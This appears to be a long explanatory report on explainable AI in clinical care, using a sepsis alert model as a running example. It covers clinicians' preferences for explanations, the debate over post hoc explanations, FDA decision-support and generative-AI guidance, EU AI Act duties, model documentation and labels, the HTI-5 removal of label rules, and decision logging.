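Clinicians usually like short explanations. Bergomi and colleagues compared a SHAP bar chart, a small decision tree and a diagram of linked probabilities. The bar chart was the most popular overall and the quickest to read. The two clinicians who thought aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on it and more than 30 on the tree.

Preferences also varied by specialty. Infectious disease specialists favoured the bar chart in 72% of their choices. Emergency physicians favoured it in 44% and the tree in 36%, and one of them said the tree resembled the mental flowcharts emergency doctors already use. Bergomi and colleagues suspect that the bar chart's simplicity could encourage over-reliance, while the effort of reading a tree might make clinicians think harder. They did not test this, because clinicians saw all three explanations before being asked whether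 they agreed with a prediction.

Some clinicians prefer simpler explanations than heatmaps or SHAP charts. Gambetti and colleagues describe a study in which 12 radiographers preferred a simple yes or no to a heatmap. In a diabetes study, practitioners found SHAP charts too complex and preferred plain charts that compared the patient with others and suggested what to do. Written explanations can also help. When 63 clinicians looked at predictions of how much blood a chest operation would need, their trust and acceptance were higher with SHAP charts and a written clinical explanation than with the charts alone or the result alone.

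Doctors and nurses may need different amounts of detail. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung tested a prototype with four resident physicians and four intensive care nurses. The first screen showed the recommended ventilator settings, how certain the system was, and a warning if any of the patient's values were highly unusual. A second screen showed which inputs were available, how much each one mattered, and simplified rules. Both groups liked the first screen. The physicians also found the second useful, while the nurses thought it was too detailed. Putting the detail on a separate screen lets each group read as much as it wants.

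The need for explanations may also fade as clinicians get used to a system. The 14 intensive care clinicians interviewed by Rahman and colleagues expected explanations to matter most at first, and more to junior staff than senior. Later, they expected to judge the system by how often it was right. These are predictions, since the researchers interviewed each clinician once and none had used an AI-based decision support system at work. In the insulin study, junior doctors did gain most from explanations, but in the melanoma study the gain was unrelated to years of experience.

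A clinician who stops reading explanations because a system has usually been right may be more efficient, but she is also less likely to notice when it starts to go wrong. If the sepsis model began to rely on antibiotic orders after an update, the first sign on the ward might be an unfamiliar bar in the explanation chart, and clinicians who no longer open the chart would miss it.

### The "false hope" argument

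In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that clinicians should not rely on explanations to check individual outputs. People who see a heatmap tend to assume that the model detected whatever they would have looked for in the highlighted area, and the explanation may also be wrong. Ghassemi and her colleagues would prefer developers to test models thoroughly on different groups of patients, much as doctors accept drugs that work in trials even when nobody fully understands how. They still think explanations are useful for finding faults in a model as a whole.

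Sánchez similarly argues against post hoc explanations, which may persuade clinicians without helping them tell right outputs from wrong ones. He makes an exception for readable models, explicit uncertainty and sources that clinicians can check.

Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations against such critics. They argue that an approximate explanation can still help clinicians make more accurate decisions with AI and justify those decisions to others. The melanoma study somewhat supports the claim about accuracy, although the gain was small and may partly reflect practice. The *JAMA* experiment supports the critics on wrong AI advice, at least when the explanations are heatmaps. Ud Din and colleagues' review suggests that the criticism may apply less to explanations that use similar cases or contrasting arguments.

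Testing also can't do everything the critics ask of it. With a faithful explanation, a ward doctor would know whether a score had risen because of her patient's lactate or a colleague's antibiotic order, which she couldn't learn from the score alone, however thoroughly it had been tested.

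## What regulators and guidelines ask developers to build in

In the United States, software that lets a clinician check the basis of its recommendations can be exempt from regulation as a medical device. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets it. The European Union instead imposes duties on developers of high-risk AI, which includes most AI medical devices. These duties do not apply to medical devices until 2028.

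### The four US conditions

Under US law, a software function is not a device if its intended purpose meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
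3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out the agency's interpretation. The consultancy Innolitics provides a transcript of the version dated 29 January in its *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

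The first condition rules out every tool that reads scans, however good its explanations are. It can also rule out software that uses only numbers, because the FDA counts a single laboratory result as medical information but counts hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern. If the ward's sepsis model uses hourly heart rates, it probably fails the first condition.

### What the clinician must be able to review

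To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state its purpose, its intended users, the patients it is for, and the inputs and quality of data it needs. It should describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm, in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether the data represent their patients. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected values.

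Much of this is context, and it overlaps with what the Dutch clinicians interviewed by Mingels and colleagues wanted. The FDA expects this information even if the software is complex or proprietary, so a vendor can't meet the condition by claiming trade secrecy. Developers may use other approaches if these also let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation.

In one of the guidance's examples, software that ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies can pass if it provides the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and shows the drugs' warnings. In another, similar software for depression fails because it does not provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies.

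The software in another example recommends follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It fails partly because the clinician isn't told which inputs the algorithm considers, how the cases were spread across sites and patient groups, or the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". Requiring those variables comes close to requiring an explanation of a single output, but the guidance does not name a method or recommend testing whether the explanation is faithful, so a developer might try to satisfy the requirement with a plausible but wrong bar chart.

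The fourth condition also concerns what the software enables clinicians to do, which may differ from what they actually do. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests, but it does not ask for evidence that clinicians catch wrong advice. Meeting the condition is therefore weak evidence that clinicians will use their own judgement, as the *JAMA* experiment with biased models suggests.

### Urgent decisions

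According to the FDA, software that supports critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. The agency adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly.

The guidance lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as an example of a device, so the ward's system would be a device even if its model were a short points score that the doctor could add up by hand. FDA oversight can also depend on the time frame of the prediction. A tool that estimates the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid oversight, but one that predicts such an event within 24 hours can't.

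The FDA's most detailed advice on showing clinicians the basis of a recommendation is for software whose developers want to avoid device regulation. The guidance does not cover what a sepsis alert must show, because the alert is a device and other rules set the requirements for devices.

### What changed from 2022

The 2022 version of the guidance was stricter about the third condition, treating software as a device if it gave a risk score for a specific disease or recommended a single treatment. In the 2026 version, software that gives a specific output or directive still fails the condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. Such software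 is still legally a device, so the FDA could start enforcing the requirements without a new law.

In the 2022 version, urgency also counted against software under the third condition, whereas the new version addresses it mainly under the fourth. The FDA has relaxed the second condition, so software may now use information that clinicians don't commonly discuss if well-accepted sources support its relevance to patient care. The new version also warns against overloading clinicians and suggests putting the most useful information first, with more detail available on request. Jung's ventilator prototype presented information in a similar way, which suited both the nurses and the physicians.

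These changes allow more risk scores to reach clinicians without FDA review. In those cases the developer decides, at least at first, whether a clinician can review the basis of the score.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that generate text, images or other content. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and it proposes no change in policy. It contains 26 questions for the public, and comments are due by 19 October.

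*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises the framework in the FDA's discussion paper, which rates risk on two scales. One measures how far the software directs or takes action, from giving general information to acting on its own. The other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) reports some of the FDA's examples. Two products may both only provide information, but advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high risk. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive.

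The paper suggests testing these devices somewhat as doctors are tested. Developers would first run the finished device on standard test cases, then confirm its performance in more realistic settings. One option is a shadow deployment, in which the device processes real cases but clinicians don't see its output.

The paper lists ten areas for the standard tests. One is uncertainty, where false confidence about contested or outdated information counts as a safety failure. Another is communication, which includes automation bias. As Innolitics describes them, none of the ten specifically covers whether a device's stated reasons match what produced its answer. The experiments with planted hints suggest that a test for this would be useful.

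The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. For example, clinicians might review samples of real inputs and outputs, which the device or the hospital would have to keep. Innolitics strongly supports this trade, but it sells regulatory services to device makers. Lenz points out that the FDA has suggested similar trades before and, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them.

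Many of these devices will rely on a language model from another company. The paper suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file that covers, for example, where the training data came from, the model's known failures in healthcare, and whether audit logs are available. A device maker could refer to this file with permission. Clinicians would not see it. The paper acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

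Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists important questions that the FDA's paper leaves open: which generative AI functions are devices, how much evidence each level of risk would require, and how the levels relate to the FDA's three existing device classes. The law firm expects formal policy could take months or years. After the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices, in 2019, the main guidance took several years to appear.

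### Documentation, transparency and oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product. The law usually requires this for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the ward's sepsis model would very probably be high-risk.

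Article 11 requires the developer to write technical documentation showing how the system meets the Act's requirements. It must cover the system's general logic, the main design choices, the data, the test results and the arrangements for human oversight. The documentation is for regulators and assessment bodies, so a ward doctor may never see it. Under the amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), smaller companies can use a simplified form.

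Article 13 requires that the hospital receive instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". These must describe matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. A separate article requires the system to keep logs automatically.

Article 14 requires the developer to make it possible for the people overseeing the system to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override the output or stop the system. For a sepsis alert, this could mean showing when the model lacks a recent lactate value and giving the doctor a simple way to reject the alert.

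Being aware of automation bias may not help much, since the clinicians in the study by Bergomi and colleagues accepted most wrong predictions even though they had been warned that some would be wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also describe how responsibility for reducing the bias is divided unevenly between developers and the organisations that use their systems. A developer can warn about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many patients each doctor looks after and how much time she has to question an alert.

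### Does the Act require explainable AI?

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a system to be transparent enough for the hospital to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account. Neither article prescribes a particular explanation method or bans models whose workings nobody can interpret, although people often claim that the Act requires explainable AI.

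Explanation methods can help a developer comply with Article 13, and appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* links them to several parts of it. But other information may serve the same purpose. If the ward's screen showed the 40% without indicating what it predicted or for which patients the model worked, the hospital could hardly interpret it. If the developer also supplied the time frame, calibration results, alert threshold, known limits and a warning about missing data, the hospital could probably use the score appropriately without a Shapley chart.

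The Act's current text requires outputs that people can interpret, which is less than is commonly claimed. How much transparency is "sufficient" remains open to interpretation, and the technical standards that should make the Act's requirements more concrete are late. A regulator could eventually expect explanations for some kinds of medical AI.

### The right to an explanation

The Act also gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision about them. Under Article 86, they can ask the organisation that used the AI for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

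The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Medical devices are classed as high-risk under a different list, Annex I, which covers products that already have their own safety laws. A patient therefore has no right to an explanation under Article 86 merely because a medical device used AI.

There is some overlap, because Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients. If an emergency department used an AI device to decide which patients to see first, a patient whose treatment it delayed might be able to use Article 86. The ward patient probably could not, because the sepsis model used in her care monitors people already in hospital.

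Even where the right applies, it does not clearly cover the model's calculations. A hospital might satisfy it by explaining that a triage score placed the patient in a lower-priority group and that a nurse reviewed and accepted the score, and by listing the symptoms the nurse considered. This explanation could help the patient challenge the decision, but it would not show whether the model had relied on something irrelevant.

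### The 2028 date and the overlap with device law

The 2026 amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement mainly to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because she thinks they mainly buy time.

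Many systems will not have to comply even then. If a company puts a sepsis model on the market before 2 August 2028, the requirements generally apply only once it significantly changes the model's design. The company can keep selling the unchanged model to new hospitals. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which may affect some public hospitals.

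Medical devices already have to meet EU device law, which has its own documentation and safety requirements. The amendments to the AI Act moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly, but left medical devices where they were. Device makers will therefore have to follow both laws, although the amendments provide for limits on the overlap.

By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify which of the AI Act's requirements it will limit, for which products and under what conditions. These may include requirements on documentation, transparency, oversight and logging. The Commission can limit a requirement only where the product's own safety law gives equal or better protection, and it can't reduce the overall level of protection. Parliament or the Council can block its decision, normally within three months. A company designing a sepsis model now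 can't yet know which of these requirements it will have to meet under the AI Act. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to comply with both the AI Act and the product's safety law without duplicating work.

### Voluntary principles

Regulators and researchers have also published voluntary guidance, some of which asks for more than the law does. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025. They build on a 2021 version by the US, Canadian and UK regulators. In June 2024, the same three regulators published transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The FUTURE-AI guideline, published in *The BMJ* in 2025, contains 30 recommendations from 117 experts in 50 countries.

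| | Traceability | Explanation | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine learning practice | Record design and risk decisions and the reasons for them; monitor models in use | Give users clear information, including the basis for a decision when available | Whole life of the product, from design to monitoring |
| Transparency principles | Tell users about updates and newly discovered problems | Communicate the model's logic when available and suited to the audience | Whole life of the product, with information timed to users' needs |
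| FUTURE-AI | Document the tool, log its use, and audit it periodically | Ask users whether they need explanations, then test them | Needs during design, tests during evaluation, logs and audits in use |

The good practice principles focus on how people and AI perform together, so they favour testing the model with clinicians over testing it alone. They say developers should keep test data separate from training data and tell users about the data, the model's performance in relevant groups, and its limits. The 2021 text says developers should give the basis for a decision "when available", so a developer could follow it with a model that offers no explanation.

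The transparency principles cover communication in more detail. They define explainability as how well people can understand an explanation of the model's logic, and treat it as one part of transparency. They advise developers to find out who needs which information and when, and to deliver some of it at the point of use. For example, a warning about patients for whom the tool is unsuitable could appear on the alert screen as well as in the manual. The principles do not ask for a log of each decision, so a hospital could follow them and still be unable to reconstruct what a ward doctor saw at a particular time.

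FUTURE-AI is the most specific of the three on both subjects. During design, it asks developers to establish with clinicians whether the tool needs explanations, what they should achieve, and what risks they carry, such as over-reliance. It then recommends testing whether the explanations are correct before testing how they affect users. This order matters because a more plausible explanation can hide a fault in the model, as the insulin study by He and colleagues suggests. Once the tool is in use, its log should cover how people use it, including clinical decisions and any problems they encounter.

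For the sepsis model, a developer following FUTURE-AI would ask ward staff what they need before choosing a bar chart. The developer would use removal tests or similar methods to check whether the chart matches the model's behavior, and then compare clinicians' decisions with and without the chart, including when the alert is wrong.

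## Documenting data, models and changes during development

Developers of a sepsis alert model make many choices before it reaches a ward, such as which patients to leave out of the training data and how many missed cases to tolerate. An auditor can check these choices only if the team wrote them down, and the record is most useful if the team wrote it before seeing the results. A team that writes its test plan afterwards can pick the threshold or patient group that makes the model look best.

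### Intended use, data and labelling rules

The team should begin by documenting the model's intended use, including what it predicts, for whom, and what staff should do with the prediction. For the ward's model, this might be "estimates the chance that an adult on a general ward will develop sepsis within 24 hours, so that a nurse or doctor can decide whether to examine the patient". Without this statement, nobody can judge whether the training data suit the model's purpose.

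The same prediction can help or harm patients depending on how staff respond to it. The California Department of Justice (2026) describes a model at the University of California San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book those slots. Poorer and marginalised patients ended up double-booked more often than others. The same predictions might have helped them if the intended use had been to offer reminders or lifts.

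The team then records the data sources and exclusions, including how many patients it removed at each step and why. Even an exclusion that looks like routine cleaning can skew the model's predictions. For example, if the sepsis team dropped every admission without a lactate result, the model would learn from patients who were sicker than those on an ordinary ward, because doctors tend to order lactate tests for patients they are already worried about. Its risk estimates might then be too high for everyone else.

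In March 2026, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes technical standards, published IEC PAS 63621, *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices*, a specification for managing the data that manufacturers use to train, test or validate a model in a medical device. It requires a process with six stages: data requirements, planning, acquisition, development, provisioning (making the data available for use) and decommissioning.

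The manufacturer must define which data qualities, such as completeness or representativeness, matter for the intended patients. It must set acceptance criteria for each quality and explain its choices. It then checks the datasets against those criteria and documents any shortfall. If a dataset fails, the manufacturer must work out whether the data were unsuitable or something went wrong in preparing them. The data for the formal test must be separate from the data for training and tuning.

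The specification also uses the term "data of unknown provenance" for data without adequate records of how they were collected. A folder of old lactate results with no dates or hospital names would qualify. If such results got into the training data, an auditor could not check whether the same patients were also in the test data. That overlap would make the model look more accurate than it is.

IEC lets manufacturers choose the format of their documents and their own acceptance criteria. Two companies could therefore both comply while holding their data to very different quality standards, although an auditor could at least see what each had chosen and why. Specifications of this type expire automatically after four years.

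Labelling rules state how the team decided which past patients had sepsis. Billing codes are quick to extract but miss cases, while reviews by clinicians are slow, and reviewers disagree. Many researchers date a suspected infection from when a doctor ordered antibiotics and blood cultures, so the "true" label partly reflects what doctors suspected at the time. The rules should state the definition of sepsis, who applied it, how often they agreed and how they settled disagreements.

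A poor choice of label can bias a model even if the data are accurate. The California Department of Justice cites a 2019 study of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm's developers had used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of medical need. Black patients had lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. If developers document a labelling rule like this, reviewers can question it before the algorithm is used in a hospital.

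### The risk file

Medical device manufacturers generally follow ISO 14971, an international standard for risk management. They list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each harm is, reduce the risks, and decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable. They record this work in the risk file.

ISO/TS 24971-2, published in June 2026, gives guidance on applying ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, to machine learning. According to BSI's *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2*, its topics include training data, bias, explainability, transparency, cybersecurity, continuous learning and model drift, which is a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or practice change. NSF, a company that advises manufacturers, reviewed the guidance in *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) and found the expanded table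 of hazards the most useful part. Each of the table's 15 rows traces a hazard, such as overfitting or excessive trust in the output, through a sequence of events to a possible harm, and gives ways to control the risk.

NSF is less satisfied with the guidance's lack of numbers. The guidance lists drift, the reliability of data labels and the number of test patients as things for manufacturers to consider, but it sets no limit on drift and no minimum number of patients. A manufacturer could therefore cite the guidance at every step of a risk file and still rely on a test with 12 patients.

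The guidance does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF considers this boundary hard to draw, because language models are machine-learning models, and a developer can restrict one to choosing from a fixed list of answers, like an ordinary classifier. The extended version of COMPOSER, for example, adds a language model to an ordinary neural network. On a strict reading, the whole device falls outside the guidance, including the neural network, which the guidance suits well. The manufacturer would still have to manage the risks and justify its own approach to invented facts or misleading sentences in the notes.

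### Following one hazard from the risk file to the warning

Beta blockers are common heart drugs that slow the heartbeat, so a patient who takes them may develop sepsis without the fast heart rate that the ward's model relies on. If the invented patient's heart rate had stayed normal, her score would have been 22%, barely enough for an alert. If her lactate had also been slightly lower, the model would not have raised an alert.

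Traceability means that a reader can follow a hazard like this through every later document. The sepsis team's entries, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Document | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard, in the risk file | Beta blockers keep a septic patient's heart rate low. The score stays below 20%, no alert appears and treatment starts late. |
| Requirement | At the 20% threshold, the model catches at least 70% of sepsis cases in patients on beta blockers. |
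| Test, in the test plan | Run the model on 200 such cases that played no part in training. |
| Result | Version 1 caught 116 cases (58%) and failed. Version 2, which has beta blocker use as an extra input, caught 146 of 200 new cases (73%) and passed. |
| Warning to users | "Beta blockers can hide sepsis from this model. In tests, it missed 27% of cases in patients taking them and 20% in other patients." |

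The team found the problem only because it reported results by subgroup. Suppose the first test also included 800 septic patients who were not on beta blockers, and version 1 caught 80% of them. Its overall detection rate would have been about 76%, which looks respectable but would have hidden the fact that the model missed 42% of septic patients on beta blockers.

Version 2 needed 200 new cases because the team had used the first 200 to find and correct the fault, so testing on them again could have overstated its performance. The 95% interval around the observed 73% runs from about 67% to 79%, so the true rate could be below the required 70%. The test plan should therefore state in advance whether the observed rate or the lower end of the interval has to reach 70%. It should also limit false alarms, because a model could meet this requirement by flagging everyone on beta blockers.

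The test is only as reliable as the hospital's medication records. If staff often fail to record the drugs that patients take at home, some people on beta blockers will be in the wrong group and the model will not adjust their scores. The record of data sources should include how complete the medication lists are.

After testing, whoever approves the model's release should record the exact version, any failed or missing tests, and why the remaining risks are acceptable. Here, the team would have to justify releasing a model that still misses more cases in patients on beta blockers than in others. That justification should not rely heavily on the warning, which busy clinicians may ignore.

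If each entry has an identifier that the others refer to, people can follow the chain in both directions. An investigator looking into a missed case can start with the warning and find the test behind it, while a developer who wants to change how the model handles heart rate can see which tests to repeat. If a hazard has no linked test, nobody checked whether the fix worked, and a warning with no linked result may be there only to protect the company.

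### Approving changes in advance

A sepsis model may need retraining as patients, treatments and laboratory equipment change. If every new version needed regulatory review, a company might put off useful updates. In 2022, the US Congress let the FDA authorise a plan for future changes together with the device. The company can then make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. EU law has a similar arrangement for changes that the developer specified in advance and that the original assessment covered.

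The FDA's guidance asks for three parts in a predetermined change control plan. The first describes the changes the company intends to make. The second is the protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how the protocol controls those risks.

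For the ward's model, the plan might allow the company to retrain once a year on recent patients, using the same inputs and the same kind of model. The company could not use the plan to extend the model to children, because that would change its intended use. Suppose the retrained version catches 80% of all sepsis cases, up from 78%, but only 66% of those in patients on beta blockers. The protocol requires 70% for that group, so the company can't release the new version under the plan, even though it is better overall. Without that requirement, the company would probably have released it.

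The plan should also specify whether all hospitals get the same update or each gets a version adjusted to its own patients. Local versions may work better, given how differently the Epic model performed across four health systems, but each needs its own tests and version number.

An approved plan doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice when the model needs changing. Under ISO/TS 24971-2, manufacturers should cover this risk in their risk management plans when performance after launch affects safety. NSF lists the main items: how often to check for drift, what triggers retraining, when to return to an earlier version, and how to number versions of the device, the model, and the training and test data. A company can return to an earlier version only if it has kept that version in working order, along with the software it needs to run.

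### Model labels

The development documents may be thousands of pages long, and a hospital may never see most of them. A model label summarises them for people who buy or use the model.

A team at Duke University created Model Facts, a label about a page long, using a sepsis model as its example. The label gives the model's purpose, target patients, inputs, training data, test results, directions for use and warnings. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a partnership that includes health systems and technology companies, has a longer label called the Applied Model Card. It includes similar information but adds details that matter more to a buyer, such as who funded the model, how the developer tried to reduce bias, and how the developer will maintain the model. The California Department of Justice reports that CHAI introduced the card in 36 health systems in 2025.

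Participants in Mingels and colleagues' interviews said Model Facts lacked the number of patients and the exclusion criteria. The sepsis model's label might therefore begin with them: "Built on 48,000 adult admissions to general wards at three hospitals, 2021–2024. Excludes pregnant patients and those without a lactate result. Misses more cases in patients on beta blockers."

Developers usually fill in labels themselves, so a label can be wrong or flattering. In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with a healthcare AI company over allegedly false claims about its products. Traceability offers some protection, because a hospital or auditor can ask for the test that produced any number on the label.

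### The US rule that required labels

A US federal rule known as HTI-1, published in January 2024, makes labels compulsory for many clinical models. It was issued by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic record systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified systems to avoid cuts in Medicare payments, and 99% of them had one in 2024. The rule requires certified systems to provide information about their decision support tools in fields called source attributes.

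ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) lists 31 source attributes for predictive tools and 13 for tools that apply published evidence, such as a guideline. The 31 cover the tool's intended use and patients, known risks, training data, fairness, testing on outside data, performance and maintenance. Developers had to update their products by 31 December 2024, so hospitals could see the information from the start of 2025. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the software also had to let selected users edit the entries, so a hospital could add the results of its own tests. For predictive tools, developers had to manage the risks and publish information on how they did so.

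The developer of a certified system had to complete the fields for any predictive tool it supplied as part of the product. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, this included other companies' tools if the developer explicitly offered them to customers. A hospital that bought a sepsis model separately from another company was not guaranteed the same information. The rule still covered many of the models in use, because most hospitals with predictive AI get at least some of it from their record system's supplier.

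At first, ONC promoted the labels to clinicians. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (December 2024) urged them to tell their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!"

### Why the government dropped it

A year later, the government proposed removing the source attributes and the risk management requirements (Federal Register, 2025). The proposal gives practical reasons, but it also partly reflects a change of policy. President Trump had revoked the previous administration's executive order on safe AI and told agencies to reconsider actions taken under it.

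Nobody seemed to be using the labels. Developers had told the agency that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them. The agency added that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. It also had not found evidence that the labels had led a hospital to remove a poor model or test one on local data.

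The agency also said that the expected savings had not appeared. When it introduced the rule, it had estimated that better information would lead hospitals to choose more accurate models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone. Finally, developers complained that the rule was burdensome, held back innovation and did not apply to technology companies outside the certification programme.

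There is little evidence on whether clinicians used the labels. The labels had been available for less than a year, and the claim about clinicians came from a trade group for the companies that had to produce the labels. Hospitals don't normally publish how often staff open a page of their software, so some staff may have opened the labels without any public evidence of it. A saving spread over ten years would also be hard to detect in the first year. But the agency had reason to doubt that busy clinicians would read 31 fields, and supporters of the rule had no published evidence that it had improved care.

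### The objections

The proposal, which covered much more than AI, drew more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. In *AHA Comments on ASTP/ONC Health Care Technology Interoperability Proposed Rule* (2026), the American Hospital Association asked the government to keep the labels. Hospitals had told it that the rule was one of the few sources of standardised information to help them choose and install AI tools. This answers part of the government's case, because a label can help the committee that buys a sepsis model even if no doctor on the ward opens it.

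California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar case. In 2022, his office began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased and said important details were secret. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. These answers show that hospitals lacked information, but they are not evidence that the labels helped, because the inquiry began more than two years before the labels appeared.

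Bonta also cited a March 2025 CHAI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The respondents were CHAI members, including technology companies and academics, and they were giving an opinion on transparency, not reporting whether they had read a label. Neither the proposal nor the two letters include figures on how often people opened the source attributes. Developers could probably get those figures from their own software, and the figures would have settled much of the argument.

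The California Department of Justice argued that if some hospitals struggled to use the labels, the government should improve them instead of dropping them. It also pointed out that federal civil rights rules require hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which decision tools use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability. A sepsis model may well use age, and without a list of the model's inputs, a hospital would have to get that information from the vendor some other way.

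### The final rule

ONC published the final HTI-5 rule on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December. The agency removed 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but it kept its proposal on AI labels. The National Law Review reports that the rule removes the requirements to support source attributes, to let users see and edit them, and to manage the risks of predictive tools.

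Hospitals and clinicians had objected that the change would leave them to vet AI tools themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC replied to a broader version of this complaint, about all the features it was removing from certification. It said that customers probably already pay for these features and may now be able to see what each one costs, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). But ONC also assumes that developers will spend their savings on innovation rather than lower prices, so hospitals may pay the same for less information.

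Developers can still provide labels voluntarily, and hospitals can demand them in contracts. A large health system can probably insist on a completed CHAI card and the test results behind it before buying a sepsis model. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer staff to check the answers. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule. It could propose its next rule, HTI-6, before the end of 2026, but nobody yet knows whether HTI-6 will include new transparency requirements.

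Certified systems must still collect users' feedback on tools that apply published evidence. According to HIMSS, the export of that feedback should contain the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. The requirement does not cover predictive tools, so a hospital that wants the same record for its sepsis alerts must arrange it with the vendor.

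## Recording each decision so that it can be reconstructed

A hospital needs a decision log to reconstruct what a sepsis model did for a particular patient on a given night. The log stores each output with its inputs, the software versions and the clinician's response. Development documents describe only how a team built and tested the model.

### One alert, six months later

Suppose the ward patient's alert appeared at 3 a.m. Six months later, an investigator asks why it fired and what the nurse saw. A good log, with invented details, might contain:

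| Item | Entry for this alert | What the investigator can't recover without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood | Lactate 4.1, sampled at 01:50 and received at 02:35; heart rate 118 at 02:55 | What the model knew at 3 a.m., since staff may have changed the patient's record afterwards |
| Model version | Sepsis model 2.3 | Which model to rerun, and which test results apply to it |
| Preprocessing version | Release 5.1 | How the software converted units and filled in missing values before the model ran |
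| Threshold | 20% | Whether an earlier score of 18% should also have triggered an alert |
| Output | 40%, alert sent at 03:00 | The score, unless the inputs and both versions survive and still run |
| Explanation shown | Lactate 18 points, heart rate 12 | The reasons on the nurse's screen |
| Viewer | Nurse's account, ward desk computer, 03:04 | Whether anyone opened the alert |
| Response | "Doctor called", 03:06 | Whether the nurse acted on the alert or just closed it |

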